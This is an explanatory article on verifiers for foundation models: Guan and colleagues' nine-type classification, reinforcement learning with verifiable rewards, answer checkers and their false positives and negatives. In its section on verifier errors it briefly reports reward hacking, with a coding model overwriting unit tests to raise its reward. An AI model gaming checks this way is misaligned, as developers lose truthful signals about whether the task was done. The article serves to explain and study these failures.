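# Types of verifier for foundation models, classified by form, granularity, source and training

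## What a verifier does and where this classification comes from

A verifier is a program, a model or a data source that checks the output of a foundation model and returns a result. Foundation models are large neural networks, such as the language models behind chatbots, that are trained on broad collections of data and used for many tasks. The result may be as short as "correct" or as long as a page of criticism, and developers use it to pick outputs, correct them or train the model further. Answer keys, unit tests, search engines and other language models can all act as verifiers, but they catch quite different errors. *Search, Verify and Feedback* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts verifiers into nine types along four dimensions.

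Verifiers are needed because a language model can answer the same prompt correctly in one run and wrongly in another. The model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so runs on the same prompt tend to diverge. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) drew 10,000 answers to each of 128 maths problems from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model. For 98.44% of the problems at least one answer was right, but it was difficult to identify which.

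People cannot check answers at the scale that training requires. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI trained its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero on 16 sampled answers to each of 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers in total. At one minute per answer, a person working full time would need more than forty years to mark them all. Guan and colleagues likewise start from the premise that human feedback arrives too late and costs too much to cover every response a model generates in training, so verifiers take its place.

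Three more terms come up often. Suppose a prompt asks how many minutes pass between 14:40 and 17:05, and the model writes, "From 14:40 to 17:40 is 180 minutes. 17:05 is 35 minutes before 17:40. So the answer is 145." The model being checked is the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the next action. The whole text, from the first token to the final answer, is the *trajectory*, which in longer tasks also includes any calls to outside tools. Each sentence or reasoning step in the trajectory is a *thought step*. A verifier that uses an answer key checks only the 145, while another might also check the subtraction.

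### Four uses of the result

The simplest use of a verifier is filtering, usually called rejection sampling. A developer samples many outputs, discards those the verifier rejects, and fine-tunes a model on the rest, which means training it further to imitate them. DeepSeek-AI collected 600,000 reasoning samples for DeepSeek-R1 this way, keeping only correct ones, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025).

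In reinforcement learning the wrong outputs teach something too, because the verifier's result becomes a reward that can push the policy in either direction. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero an automatic check compared each final answer in maths with a reference. The training algorithm then turned the rewards for one question's group of answers into an "advantage" for each answer. With $\mu$ for the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation, an answer that earned the reward $r$ has the advantage

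$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. If 4 of 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. (This leaves out a separate reward for correct formatting.) If all 16 get the same reward, the numerator is zero for every answer and the model learns nothing from the question. Over the training run, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This kind of training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes it as the basis of most open reasoning models.

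A verifier can also choose among samples after training. In best-of-N selection, a system generates N outputs and returns the one the verifier prefers. Brown and colleagues tried repeated sampling on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250. An issue counts as solved in the second figure if any attempt passes the repository's tests, so the same tests both choose the answer and grade it. A programmer with a new bug report may have no such tests. For maths problems, where they had no automatic checker to choose the answer, they used majority vote or a reward model (a model that learns to score outputs). Going from 100 samples to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the largest improvement in the accuracy of the chosen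 answer was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

The remaining use is advice, where the result goes back to a model, which revises its work. Google DeepMind's mathematics agent Aletheia has a verifier that looks for flaws in a candidate solution and describes them in ordinary language. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) explains that a solution with small flaws goes to a reviser, while one with a critical flaw goes back to the generator for a new start. Advice can also come from a proof checker, as it does in Aria, the system in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026). The checker's error message and the unproved goal go to an agent, which repairs the proof and resubmits it until the checker accepts it or the attempts run out. Either system would have little to work with if it learned only that an attempt was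 wrong. For this reason, the prompt for the verifier in *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), another many-agent system for mathematics, requests a feedback document that locates every material defect.

### When the verifier is wrong

A *false positive* is a wrong output that the verifier accepts, and a *false negative* is a correct output that it rejects. If the reference answer is "1/2" and the policy writes "0.5", a checker that compares them character by character produces a false negative. The counts below are invented and cover 1,000 sampled answers to one problem.

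| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 360 | 40 (false negatives) | 400 |
| Wrong answers | 30 (false positives) | 570 | 600 |
| Total | 390 | 610 | 1,000 |

*Precision* is the share of accepted answers that are correct, here 360 of 390, or 92%. *Recall* is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, here 360 of 400, or 90%. The two can differ. For rule-based answer checkers in mathematics, Gupta and Joshi report a precision of at least 0.99 and an average recall between 0.86 and 0.93, so almost every answer these checkers accept is correct, but they reject roughly one correct answer in ten.

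Precision depends on the policy as well as on the verifier. On a harder problem, only 40 of the 1,000 answers might be correct. If the verifier still accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, it accepts 36 correct answers and 48 wrong ones, and its precision drops to 43%.

This matters a great deal for best-of-N selection. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived an exact formula for a system that submits one of the accepted answers at random, and submits nothing if the verifier accepts none. Let $p$ be the chance that a sample is correct, $\tau$ the chance that the verifier accepts a correct sample, and $f$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A sample is then both correct and accepted with probability $a = \tau p$, and accepted at all with probability $s = \tau p + f(1-p)$. If the samples are independent, the chance of submitting a correct answer after $N$ of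 them is

$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right)$$

As $N$ grows, the bracket approaches 1 and success approaches $a/s$, the verifier's precision on that problem. On the harder problem above, 100 samples include at least one correct answer 98% of the time, but the system submits a correct one only 43% of the time, and more sampling will not change that. A system that instead submits the highest-scoring answer has a different ceiling, set by the precision among the very top scores, which may be higher or lower than the average.

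All of these quantities depend on what the designer counts as correct. Gupta and Joshi point out that a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning, but not if only the final answer matters. Measuring the errors also requires a second, better check. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) could compute precision and recall for a language model that predicts whether code will pass its tests because they could also run the tests, though they caution that a finite set of tests does not establish that a program is right on every input. If a verifier returns a score, someone has to choose a threshold before errors can be counted, and a stricter threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives.

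*Reward hacking* means that a policy raises its reward from the verifier without doing the intended task better. For example, a coding model may overwrite the unit tests. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) lists this among several such tricks. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, connect reward hacking to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They explain that strong training pushes the policy towards unusual outputs, where the verifier's reward no longer matches the designer's aim.

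### Search, verify and feedback

Guan and colleagues posted *Search, Verify and Feedback* on 18 November 2024, about two months before DeepSeek-R1 made RLVR popular. Most of the eleven authors work at the Chinese Information Processing Laboratory of the Institute of Software, Chinese Academy of Sciences; Bowen Yu is at Alibaba's Qwen team and Jie Lou is at Xiaohongshu. They propose the name "verifier engineering" for a way of improving foundation models after their initial training, and present it as the latest stage in the history of machine learning. At first, experts designed by hand the features a model would use. Later, the effort went into collecting and labelling large datasets. Guan and colleagues argue that labelling has now reached its practical limit, because good annotations cost too much and people struggle to give useful guidance to models that match or surpass them, so automatic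 verifiers should supply more of the training signal. They also call verifier engineering a fundamental path to artificial general intelligence, but their classification does not depend on that claim.

Their process has three stages. *Search* generates candidate outputs, either as a single sequence of tokens or as a tree that branches into several continuations at each point. *Verify* applies one or more verifiers to the candidates. *Feedback* uses the results to improve what the model produces, and includes all four uses described earlier. Filtering and reinforcement learning, which Guan and colleagues call training-based, change the model's parameters. They add a third training method, preference learning, which uses the verifier's results to build pairs of better and worse outputs. Selection and advice leave the parameters unchanged. Guan and colleagues call selection "verifier-guided"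 feedback, in which the model isn't given the verifier's result, and advice "verifier-aware" feedback, in which it is.

Formally, Guan and colleagues treat a verifier as a reward function that depends on a goal. They write its result as

$$F \leftarrow R_g(s_{t-1}, a_t)$$

where $s_{t-1}$ is the prompt together with the text so far, $a_t$ is the next token, and $g$ is the goal, such as helpfulness or honesty. The subscript $g$ is the important part. A correct but rambling answer deserves a high reward if the goal is accurate mathematics and a low one if the goal is brevity, so a verifier has error rates only relative to some goal.

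The definition does not fit all nine types neatly. In the paper's mathematics, the policy maximises an expected sum of rewards, which requires numbers, yet several of the types return text. A retrieved web page can serve directly as advice, but it must be converted into a score before it can be added to a sum. The framework is also very broad. Guan and colleagues describe even ordinary supervised fine-tuning as having a verifier, one that marks each token of the training text as right and every other token as wrong. Given this breadth, it is less surprising that a stored answer key counts as a verifier in its own right.

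They want a classification because they think no single verifier is enough. They recommend a rule for checking explicit limits on length or format, and a language model for judging whether an answer reads fluently. The reward for a goal then combines several partial rewards, and they cite a result from learning theory to argue that many weak verifiers can together give a reliable evaluation. This is optimistic if the verifiers make the same mistakes, which they often do. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. A collection of verifiers is more useful when its members fail in different ways, so anyone assembling one needs to know how the types differ.

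Guan and colleagues also want a system that automatically sends each instruction to suitable verifiers and resolves conflicts between their results. They add that the usual measures of verifier quality correlate only weakly with models' downstream performance, and they ask for a systematic account of where each type works or fails. They observe that different tasks need different forms of result and checks on different amounts of the output. These are two of the four dimensions in their classification. The other two are whether a program or a model produces the result and whether the verifier needs its own training.

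## The four dimensions and the nine types of verifier

Guan and colleagues distinguish four verification forms, or kinds of result. Binary feedback is yes or no, score feedback is a number, ranking feedback puts several outputs in order, and text feedback is written language such as a critique. They describe the forms, in this order, as an "increasing gradient of information richness".

Granularity is the unit that a verifier evaluates. A token-level verifier evaluates individual next-token predictions, a thought-level verifier single thought steps, and a trajectory-level verifier the full trajectory. Most reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a policy on a learned model of people's preferences, scores only the full trajectory. Guan and colleagues prefer smaller units because a rating for a whole answer has to combine many smaller judgements, which makes it hard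 to get right. They also argue that training on such ratings encourages the model to learn shortcuts. They add that people find small units easier to score when they can see the full trajectory, so a verifier may need to read much more than the unit it scores.

A verifier's source is either a program or a model. Program-based verifiers apply fixed rules, so the same output always gets the same result and a developer can see why, but they may work poorly in complex or changing situations. Model-based verifiers use a probabilistic model, which adapts better to context but adds uncertainty and can take a lot of computing power.

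The last dimension, extra training, is whether developers must train the verifier specifically for verification before using it. Guan and colleagues expect trained verifiers to be more accurate in their own domain than verifiers that reuse an existing model, but more dependent on their training data and less reliable when the data change.

Their table classifies nine types of verifier by the four dimensions, with a slash between alternatives. A golden annotation is a reference answer or label that developers treat as correct. An outcome reward model (ORM) is a trained model that rates complete outputs, and a process reward model (PRM) rates individual steps. A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between people, places and things.

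| Verifier type | Verification form | Granularity | Verifier source | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden annotation | Binary/Text | Thought step/Full trajectory | Program | No |
| Rule-based | Binary/Text | Thought step/Full trajectory | Program | No |
| Code interpreter | Binary/Score/Text | Token/Thought step/Full trajectory | Program | No |
| ORM | Binary/Score/Rank/Text | Full trajectory | Model | Yes |
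| Language model | Binary/Score/Rank/Text | Thought step/Full trajectory | Model | Yes |
| Tool | Binary/Score/Rank/Text | Token/Thought step/Full trajectory | Program | No |
| Search engine | Text | Thought step/Full trajectory | Program | No |
| PRM | Score | Token/Thought step | Model | Yes |
| Knowledge graph | Text | Thought step/Full trajectory | Program | No |

### One answer and nine verifiers

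Suppose a user asks how old Marie Curie was when she received her first Nobel Prize, and the policy writes, "Marie Curie was born in Paris in 1867. She received her first Nobel Prize in 1903. 1903 minus 1867 is 36. So the answer is 36." The response has four thought steps. The answer is right, but the first step gets her birthplace wrong. According to *Marie Curie*, a page on the Nobel Prize's official website, she was born in Warsaw on 7 November 1867 and won the physics prize in 1903. She had already turned 36 by the award ceremony, which takes place on 10 December.

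The next table gives each type a plausible set-up. The results, including all the scores, are illustrative.

| Type | Set-up | Unit | Result | Catches the wrong birthplace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden annotation | Stored answer "36" | Full trajectory | Correct | No |
| Rule-based | Test that the answer is a whole number from 0 to 120 | Full trajectory | Pass | No |
| Code interpreter | Runs 1903 − 1867 | Step 3 | "36" | No |
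| ORM | Trained on whether final answers are right | Full trajectory | 0.94 | No |
| Language model | Prompt to check every statement | Full trajectory | "The age is right, but Curie was born in Warsaw." | Yes |
| Tool | Date calculator, given both full dates | Step 3 | "36 years, 33 days" | No |
| Search engine | Query for Curie's birthplace | Step 1 | A page that mentions Warsaw | Yes, after a comparison |
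| PRM | Trained on whether each step is true | Each step | 0.06, 0.97, 0.99, 0.96 | Yes |
| Knowledge graph | Lookup of Curie's birthplace | Step 1 | "Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw" | Yes, after a comparison |

The search engine and the knowledge graph only supply evidence, so another program or model has to detect that Warsaw and Paris are different cities.

Other set-ups would change several of the answers. A golden annotation that included the birthplace could expose the error, while a language model told to check only the final answer would probably accept the response. A PRM trained to predict which steps lead to correct answers might also give the first step a high score, because the birthplace error does not affect the subtraction. An ORM trained on factual accuracy might lower its score, perhaps to 0.60, but a developer could not tell from that number which sentence to fix.

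In this example the code interpreter and the knowledge graph match on all four dimensions. Both are programs that need no training and return text about a single thought step. Only the knowledge graph exposes the error, because it contains Curie's birthplace and the code interpreter does not. The classification leaves out the facts a verifier can draw on, which matter more here than any of the four dimensions.

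The miss could affect training. If the response gets a reward of 1 because its answer matches "36", and other sampled responses to the question get 0, training makes the whole response more probable, including the sentence about Paris.

### How much information each form carries

The order binary, score, rank, text puts rankings above scores. To test this, one can ask which results a developer could compute from which others. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, set out a formal version of this test for data that reveal something about a hidden reward function $R$. A data source $f$ is at least as informative as a source $g$ if, for every pair of reward functions,

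$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \implies g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

In words, if two reward functions give the same result under $f$, they also give the same result under $g$. This holds whenever we can compute $g$'s result from $f$'s, because computation can discard information about $R$ but cannot add any. For some pairs of sources, the condition fails in both directions, so the two together provide more information about $R$ than either does alone.

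The same reasoning applies to a verifier's results:

| From | To binary | To score | To rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | – | 1 or 0, with nothing between | Accepted above rejected, with ties inside each group |
| Score | Apply a threshold; distances disappear | – | Sort; distances disappear, and equal scores tie |
| Rank | Needs a cut-off from elsewhere | Needs assumptions about distances | – |
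| Text | Works if the text implies a verdict | Works if the verdict has degrees; the explanation disappears | Works if the text compares the outputs or supports a score for each |

A verifier might score four outputs, A to D, at 0.92, 0.88, 0.41 and 0.12. A threshold of 0.5 accepts A and B and rejects C and D, and sorting the scores gives the ranking A, B, C, D. Scores of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 would give the same ranking, but every output would fail the threshold, so the ranking does not determine the binary results. The binary results do not determine the ranking either, because they don't show whether A is better than B. Scores therefore belong above both binary results and rankings, and neither of those belongs above the other.

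Counting the possible results leads to the same conclusion. A choice among $n$ equally likely results carries $\log_2 n$ bits. For four outputs, binary results carry at most 4 bits (16 possible sets), a ranking without ties at most 4.6 bits (24 possible orders), and scores on a 20-point scale at most 17.3 bits. For two outputs, the limit is 2 bits for binary results and 1 bit for a ranking. A verifier that gives almost every output 18 out of 20 conveys much less than the limit.

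#### Scores into rankings

Sorting produces a complete ranking only if no two scores are equal, and language models that give whole-number scores often produce ties. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to score attempts at Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks that an agent carries out through a computer's command line. With one evaluation each, 26.7% of comparisons ended in a tie. Their remedy uses the probabilities that the model assigns to all the possible scores, where an ordinary judge keeps only the most probable one. With $p(v_g)$ for the probability of the score token $v_g$ and $\phi(v_g)$ for its numerical value, the new score is

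$$\sum_{g=1}^{G} p(v_g)\,\phi(v_g)$$

Suppose the model assigns 55% probability to a score of 5 and 45% to a score of 4 for one output, and 95% and 5% for another. An ordinary judge gives both a 5, but their probability-weighted averages are 4.55 and 4.95.

Kwok and colleagues examined two attempts to speed up a slow database query. The correct attempt compared its output with that of the original query, and the failed one never made this check on the actual database. In 100 evaluations on a five-point scale, the ordinary judge preferred the correct attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. Averages on the same scale removed all the ties, preferring the correct attempt 69 times and the failed one 31 times. On a 20-point scale, the averages preferred the correct attempt 77 times. If the ordinary judge had settled its ties by tossing a coin, it would have been right only about 56 times, so the probabilities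 do contain useful information. A finer scale preserves more of the assessment the model has already made but, as Kwok and colleagues point out, gives it no new information about the output.

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that two distributions over scores can give the same discrete score but have different averages, so the discrete score discards information. The average also discards information, because a model that is certain of a 3 and a model that is split evenly between 1 and 5 both average 3.

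A judge can also rank outputs by comparing them in pairs, but its comparisons can conflict with its scores and with each other. With Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the judge, Wang and colleagues found that scores and comparisons conflicted for 23.32% of pairs. In 15.22% of the small groups of responses they tested, the comparisons contradicted each other. For example, the judge might rank A above B, B above C and C above A, or it might rate A equal to B and B equal to C but not A equal to C. Most of the contradictions involved ties. Using the judge's probabilities reduced these rates to 14.89% and 4.40%.

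No ranking fits a set of contradictory comparisons. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) proposes measuring the inconsistency as the smallest number of comparisons that would have to change to give a valid ranking, possibly with ties. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, that number is one.

#### Rankings into scores

Guan and colleagues give Bradley–Terry reward models as an example of score feedback. These models learn their scores from comparisons, so they depend on the conversion that the table above marks as needing assumptions. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the chance of someone preferring $y_2$ to $y_1$ depends only on the difference between their scores $r$:

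$$P(y_2 \succ y_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(y_1) - r(y_2)}}$$

If people choose $y_2$ in 75% of repeated comparisons, its score must be higher by $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons with this kind of noise reveal the sizes of differences, which perfectly consistent comparisons never do. If everyone always chose the better answer, it would win 100% of comparisons whether its advantage was tiny or huge.

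Real data rarely meet these conditions. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) observe in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that a typical dataset contains only one comparison for each pair of responses, so there is no frequency to measure. They also doubt that frequency reflects importance. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and accurate health information over dangerous advice, so Bradley–Terry would treat the two improvements as equally large.

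This matters when a developer has to choose between models. In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, one model corrects a critical medical error, a gain of 100, while another does slightly better on two other prompts, a gain of 0.2 on each. Counting wins favours the second model by two to one, although the first model's improvement is far more valuable. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using only such comparisons can always find the most preferred model.

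They instead asked five annotators how much they would pay for the better response, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. On held-out data, a model trained on these amounts predicted the annotators' valuations with 55.92% less squared error than one trained on comparisons alone. The test favours the model trained on the same kind of data, but the amounts would not have helped if they had been pure noise.

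#### Text

A binary reward or a single preference label gives one bit per output, as Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. Text can point to an error, name the requirement the output violates, or suggest a correction. It can also state a score or a ranking, so in principle it can contain everything the other forms contain, though a particular text may not. A sentence that only reports a score of 0.92 adds nothing to the number, and a page about Curie's life contains no verdict on the policy's answer.

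*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much the content matters. In its setup, a learner must find a hidden sequence of $L$ correct reasoning steps, with $|S|$ candidates for each step. The example column below uses 10 candidates and 4 steps and ignores constant factors.

| Feedback on each attempt | Difficulty of learning grows as | Example |
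|---|---|---|
| Whether all the steps are correct | $\lvert S\rvert^L$ | 10,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | $\lvert S\rvert \cdot L$ | 40 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | $L$ | 4 |
| The full correct solution | constant | 1 |

A learner that finds out only whether the whole sequence is right may have to try every combination. If it also learns where the first mistake is, it can keep the steps before that point and try the candidates for one step at a time. The drop from 10,000 to 40 therefore comes from finer granularity, and it doesn't require language, since a single number can give the position of a step. A correction helps even more, because the learner no longer has to search through the candidates. Random text is useless, and its difficulty is infinite by the measure that Xu and colleagues use. They prove that feedback is never harder to learn from than a reward if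 it lets the learner detect every difference that the reward would show.

Even informative text needs a training method that can use it. *Text2Grad* (2025) converts written critiques into numerical rewards for particular spans of the output, which keeps the critique's information about where the problems are. It did better than training on a single score per output in summarisation, code generation and question answering.

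Song and colleagues leave the critique as text. The policy writes an answer, receives a critique and writes a revision. Training then makes the revision more probable as a response to the original question alone. When they used ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts, the policy became better at revising, but its first attempts hardly improved.

### Overlaps in the table

The last two columns of the classification, source and training, carry the same information, because all three model-based types need extra training and the six program-based types don't need any.

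A program with fixed rules has nothing to train, so the training column is useful only if it separates some model-based verifiers from others. Guan and colleagues make this separation in their prose, where they write that verifiers without extra training often rely on existing models. One of the works they cite for this is a study of language models as judges. Yet the table's entry for language models is "Yes". An entry of "Yes/No" would have shown that some language models are used as verifiers without extra training.

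The table omits untrained model-based verifiers, which are practical and can be very good. Kwok and colleagues tested their method on pairs of robot videos, where the verifier had to pick the one showing more progress on a task. With this method, the general-purpose model Qwen 3.6 35B chose correctly 87.4% of the time without further training. Two reward models trained on robotics data, RoboReward-8B and Robometer-4B, reached 81.4% and 78.8%, although trained verifiers are expected to be more accurate in their own domain. The Qwen model is several times larger, which may have helped, but size cannot be the whole explanation, because the same model reached only 70.8% with ordinary discrete scores.

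Some rows also overlap. Golden annotations and rule-based checks have identical entries in all four columns, as do search engines and knowledge graphs, so the nine types have only seven distinct profiles. The tool row allows every form at every granularity. Code interpreters and search engines are also tools in the ordinary sense, and the tool row includes everything in their rows.

Part of the trouble is that the rows describe different kinds of thing. Golden annotations and knowledge graphs are reference data, which a rule or a model must compare with an output to check it. Even the simplest verifier in the Curie example needs both the stored answer "36" and a rule for matching it. Code interpreters and search engines are tools that run code or retrieve documents. ORMs and PRMs are models defined by their job, whereas a language model is a kind of model that can do either job. A language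 model trained to score complete outputs fits the language-model row and the ORM row equally well.

Guan and colleagues sometimes assign a system to more than one type. They list both golden annotations and rule-based checks for Math-Shepherd, which trains a policy to solve maths problems. By June 2025, the online repository for *Search, Verify and Feedback* listed the type of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as "Binary Verifier", which is a form and not one of the nine types. The label is understandable because this kind of training can use answer keys, rules or unit tests, all of which give a yes-or-no result.

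## Golden annotations and rule-based checks

A golden annotation can be used to verify an output only if a rule compares the two, so most systems combine the annotation and the rule in one verifier. Guan and colleagues list STaR, an early method for training a model on its own solutions, under golden annotations. Elsewhere they cite it as an example of "rule-based verifiers to compare solution outcomes", which is also correct.

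*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) writes the reward as $R(\tau, a)$, where $\tau$ is the output, $a$ the annotation and $R$ the rule. A reward can therefore be wrong because the annotation is wrong or because the rule compares it incorrectly with the output.

### Filtering solutions in STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a model to write out its reasoning, but few datasets contain reasoning as well as questions and answers. In *STaR*, they gave GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, a few worked examples and had it solve the rest of a dataset in the same style. A rule compared each final answer with the one in the dataset. They fine-tuned GPT-J on the solutions whose answers matched, used the improved model to generate new solutions, and repeated the process until accuracy levelled off.

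This filter approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If $x$ is the question, $\hat r$ the model's reasoning, $\hat y$ its answer and $y$ the reference answer, training changes the parameters in the direction

$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)\,\nabla \log p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{r}_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

The verifier consists only of the factor $\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)$, which is 1 when the model's answer $\hat{y}_i$ matches the reference answer $y_i$ and 0 otherwise. Wrong solutions therefore contribute nothing to training, whereas the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero made them less probable.

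A model that always fails on a question never produces a solution to learn from. For these questions, Zelikman and colleagues put the correct answer into the prompt as a hint and asked for reasoning that leads to it. They then removed the hint and trained the model on the reasoning as if it had found the answer unaided. Here the model reads the annotation as text, which may explain the "Text" entry for golden annotations in the table.

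The next table gives GPT-J's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on final answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA this nearly equals the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger.

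The filter checks only the final answer, so the reasoning written before a lucky guess also goes into the training set. With five options, a guess is right 20% of the time. Some accepted solutions asserted that the right option had the property in the question without explaining why. Sampling more varied solutions produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and on addition problems the written steps eventually became meaningless.

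### How an answer checker works

For multiple-choice questions, the rule only has to compare two letters. Mathematical answers are harder to check because the same number can take many forms. For example, the dataset may store the reference answer 1/2 in LaTeX as `\frac{1}{2}`, while the policy ends its response with "The probability is `\boxed{0.5}`."

1. **Extraction.** The checker finds the part of the response that is the answer. Prompts often ask the policy to put its answer in a box, so the checker looks for the box and takes out `0.5`.
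2. **Normalisation.** It removes differences that have no mathematical meaning, such as extra spaces, dollar signs and alternative commands for the same fraction. Here nothing changes.
3. **Comparison.** It compares `0.5` with `\frac{1}{2}` as strings of characters, and they differ. A simple checker stops here and rejects a correct answer. A better one converts both to numbers, finds that they are equal and accepts. If the answers contain variables, as in $(a+5)(b+2)$ and $ab+2a+5b+10$, an algebra program can subtract one from the other and test whether the difference simplifies to zero.

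Loose answer extraction can make a checker accept wrong answers. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tested checkers on 120 wrong maths answers. A checker that did not require a marked final answer accepted 100 of them. Requiring the marker reduced this to 28, and a stricter comparison of numbers reduced it to zero.

The comparison of numbers needs some tolerance, or a policy that writes 0.33333 for 1/3 gets no credit. One common choice is to accept an answer $\hat y$ if

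$$\frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{|y|} \le 10^{-4}$$

A relative tolerance of one part in ten thousand works for measurements but not for counts. If the right answer is 10,000, the checker also accepts 10,001. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested a checker with this tolerance on answers that were off by one. The checker rejected all of them when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted all of them when it was 10,000 or more.

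### Correct answers that checkers reject

Xin's audit mainly measured the opposite error, rejecting correct answers. It rewrote 4,990 reference answers in 43 ways, many of which cannot change the mathematical meaning. A checker that rejects one of these meaning-preserving rewrites is wrong, so nobody has to judge the case. The audit collected 307,420 results from four checkers, two of which are configurations of Math-Verify, a widely used library from Hugging Face.

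| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Main source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation (50% of failures), fractions against decimals (32%) |
| Strings, then numbers, then algebra | 87.3% | Crashes, about half of them on unreduced fractions |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74%) |

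Most of these failures have trivial causes, although earlier explanations blamed the difficulty of reading LaTeX. Both configurations of Math-Verify accept `\frac{1}{2}` but reject it when a full stop follows. The string normaliser rejected 25.4% of rewrites that swapped fractions and decimals, such as 1/2 and 0.5, and Math-Verify's plain configuration rejected 19.1%.

These percentages are not error rates for real training, because a policy does not produce all 43 kinds of rewrite equally often, and a full stop will usually fall outside the box. Xin also scored each checker only on the kinds of answer it is claimed to support, so the four figures cover somewhat different sets. Even so, the two configurations of Math-Verify gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the equivalent pairs, so readers of a paper that names only the library can't tell which answers counted as correct.

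*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often real model outputs rejected by a rule-based checker were in fact correct. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answered each of the more than 250,000 maths problems in Big-Math four times, and 226,000 of its responses had a boxed answer but failed the checker. Two language models re-examined each of these, and a response counted as correct only if both judged it correct. By this standard, 87,000 of the rejected responses, or 38.5%, were correct. The researchers read 200 of these and found one mistake. The most common cause of these wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and by differences of notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

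The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, not of the correct ones. The model wrote about a million responses, so if the checker accepted most of the others, it rejected roughly a tenth of the correct answers. This is consistent with the recall Gupta and Joshi report for mathematics. On general science questions, where more answers are in words, they report a recall of only 0.35 to 0.58.

The checker's 10% error rate does the most harm on hard questions, where a policy may produce only one or two right answers in a group. If the checker rejects those too, every answer gets 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group. Early in one training run, the checker found no correct answer for 50% of the questions, compared with 35% for the language models.

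In *TinyV*, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a back-up model with 1.5 billion parameters to recognise correct answers that the rule had rejected. The system consults it only after a rejection, so it adds only about 6% overhead to training. Over four benchmarks, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B after training was 54.46% with the back-up and 51.82% without it. Nearly all of the gain came from a benchmark that the researchers had built from questions with hard-to-check answers, where accuracy rose from 58.64% to 68.68%. Accuracy on the other three changed by about a point each, and fell on one of them. The training questions were also ones on which the rule was known to fail, so the gain on an ordinary dataset may be smaller. A back-up of this kind can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it can add false positives, and Gupta and Joshi note that the paper does not report its false-positive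 rate.

### Rules that need no reference answer

Some rules use no annotation. A program can count the words in a response, test whether the answer is in a box, or search for forbidden words. Guan and colleagues recommend rules for explicit limits but are more cautious about keyword filters for harmful content, since a paraphrase often gets past them.

A format check reliably verifies format but little else. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* includes 500 wrong tool calls in JSON, a text format for structured data. A checker that tested only the keys (field names) accepted 437 of them. Testing the tool name as well reduced this to 374, and adding a test of the argument values reduced it to 187.

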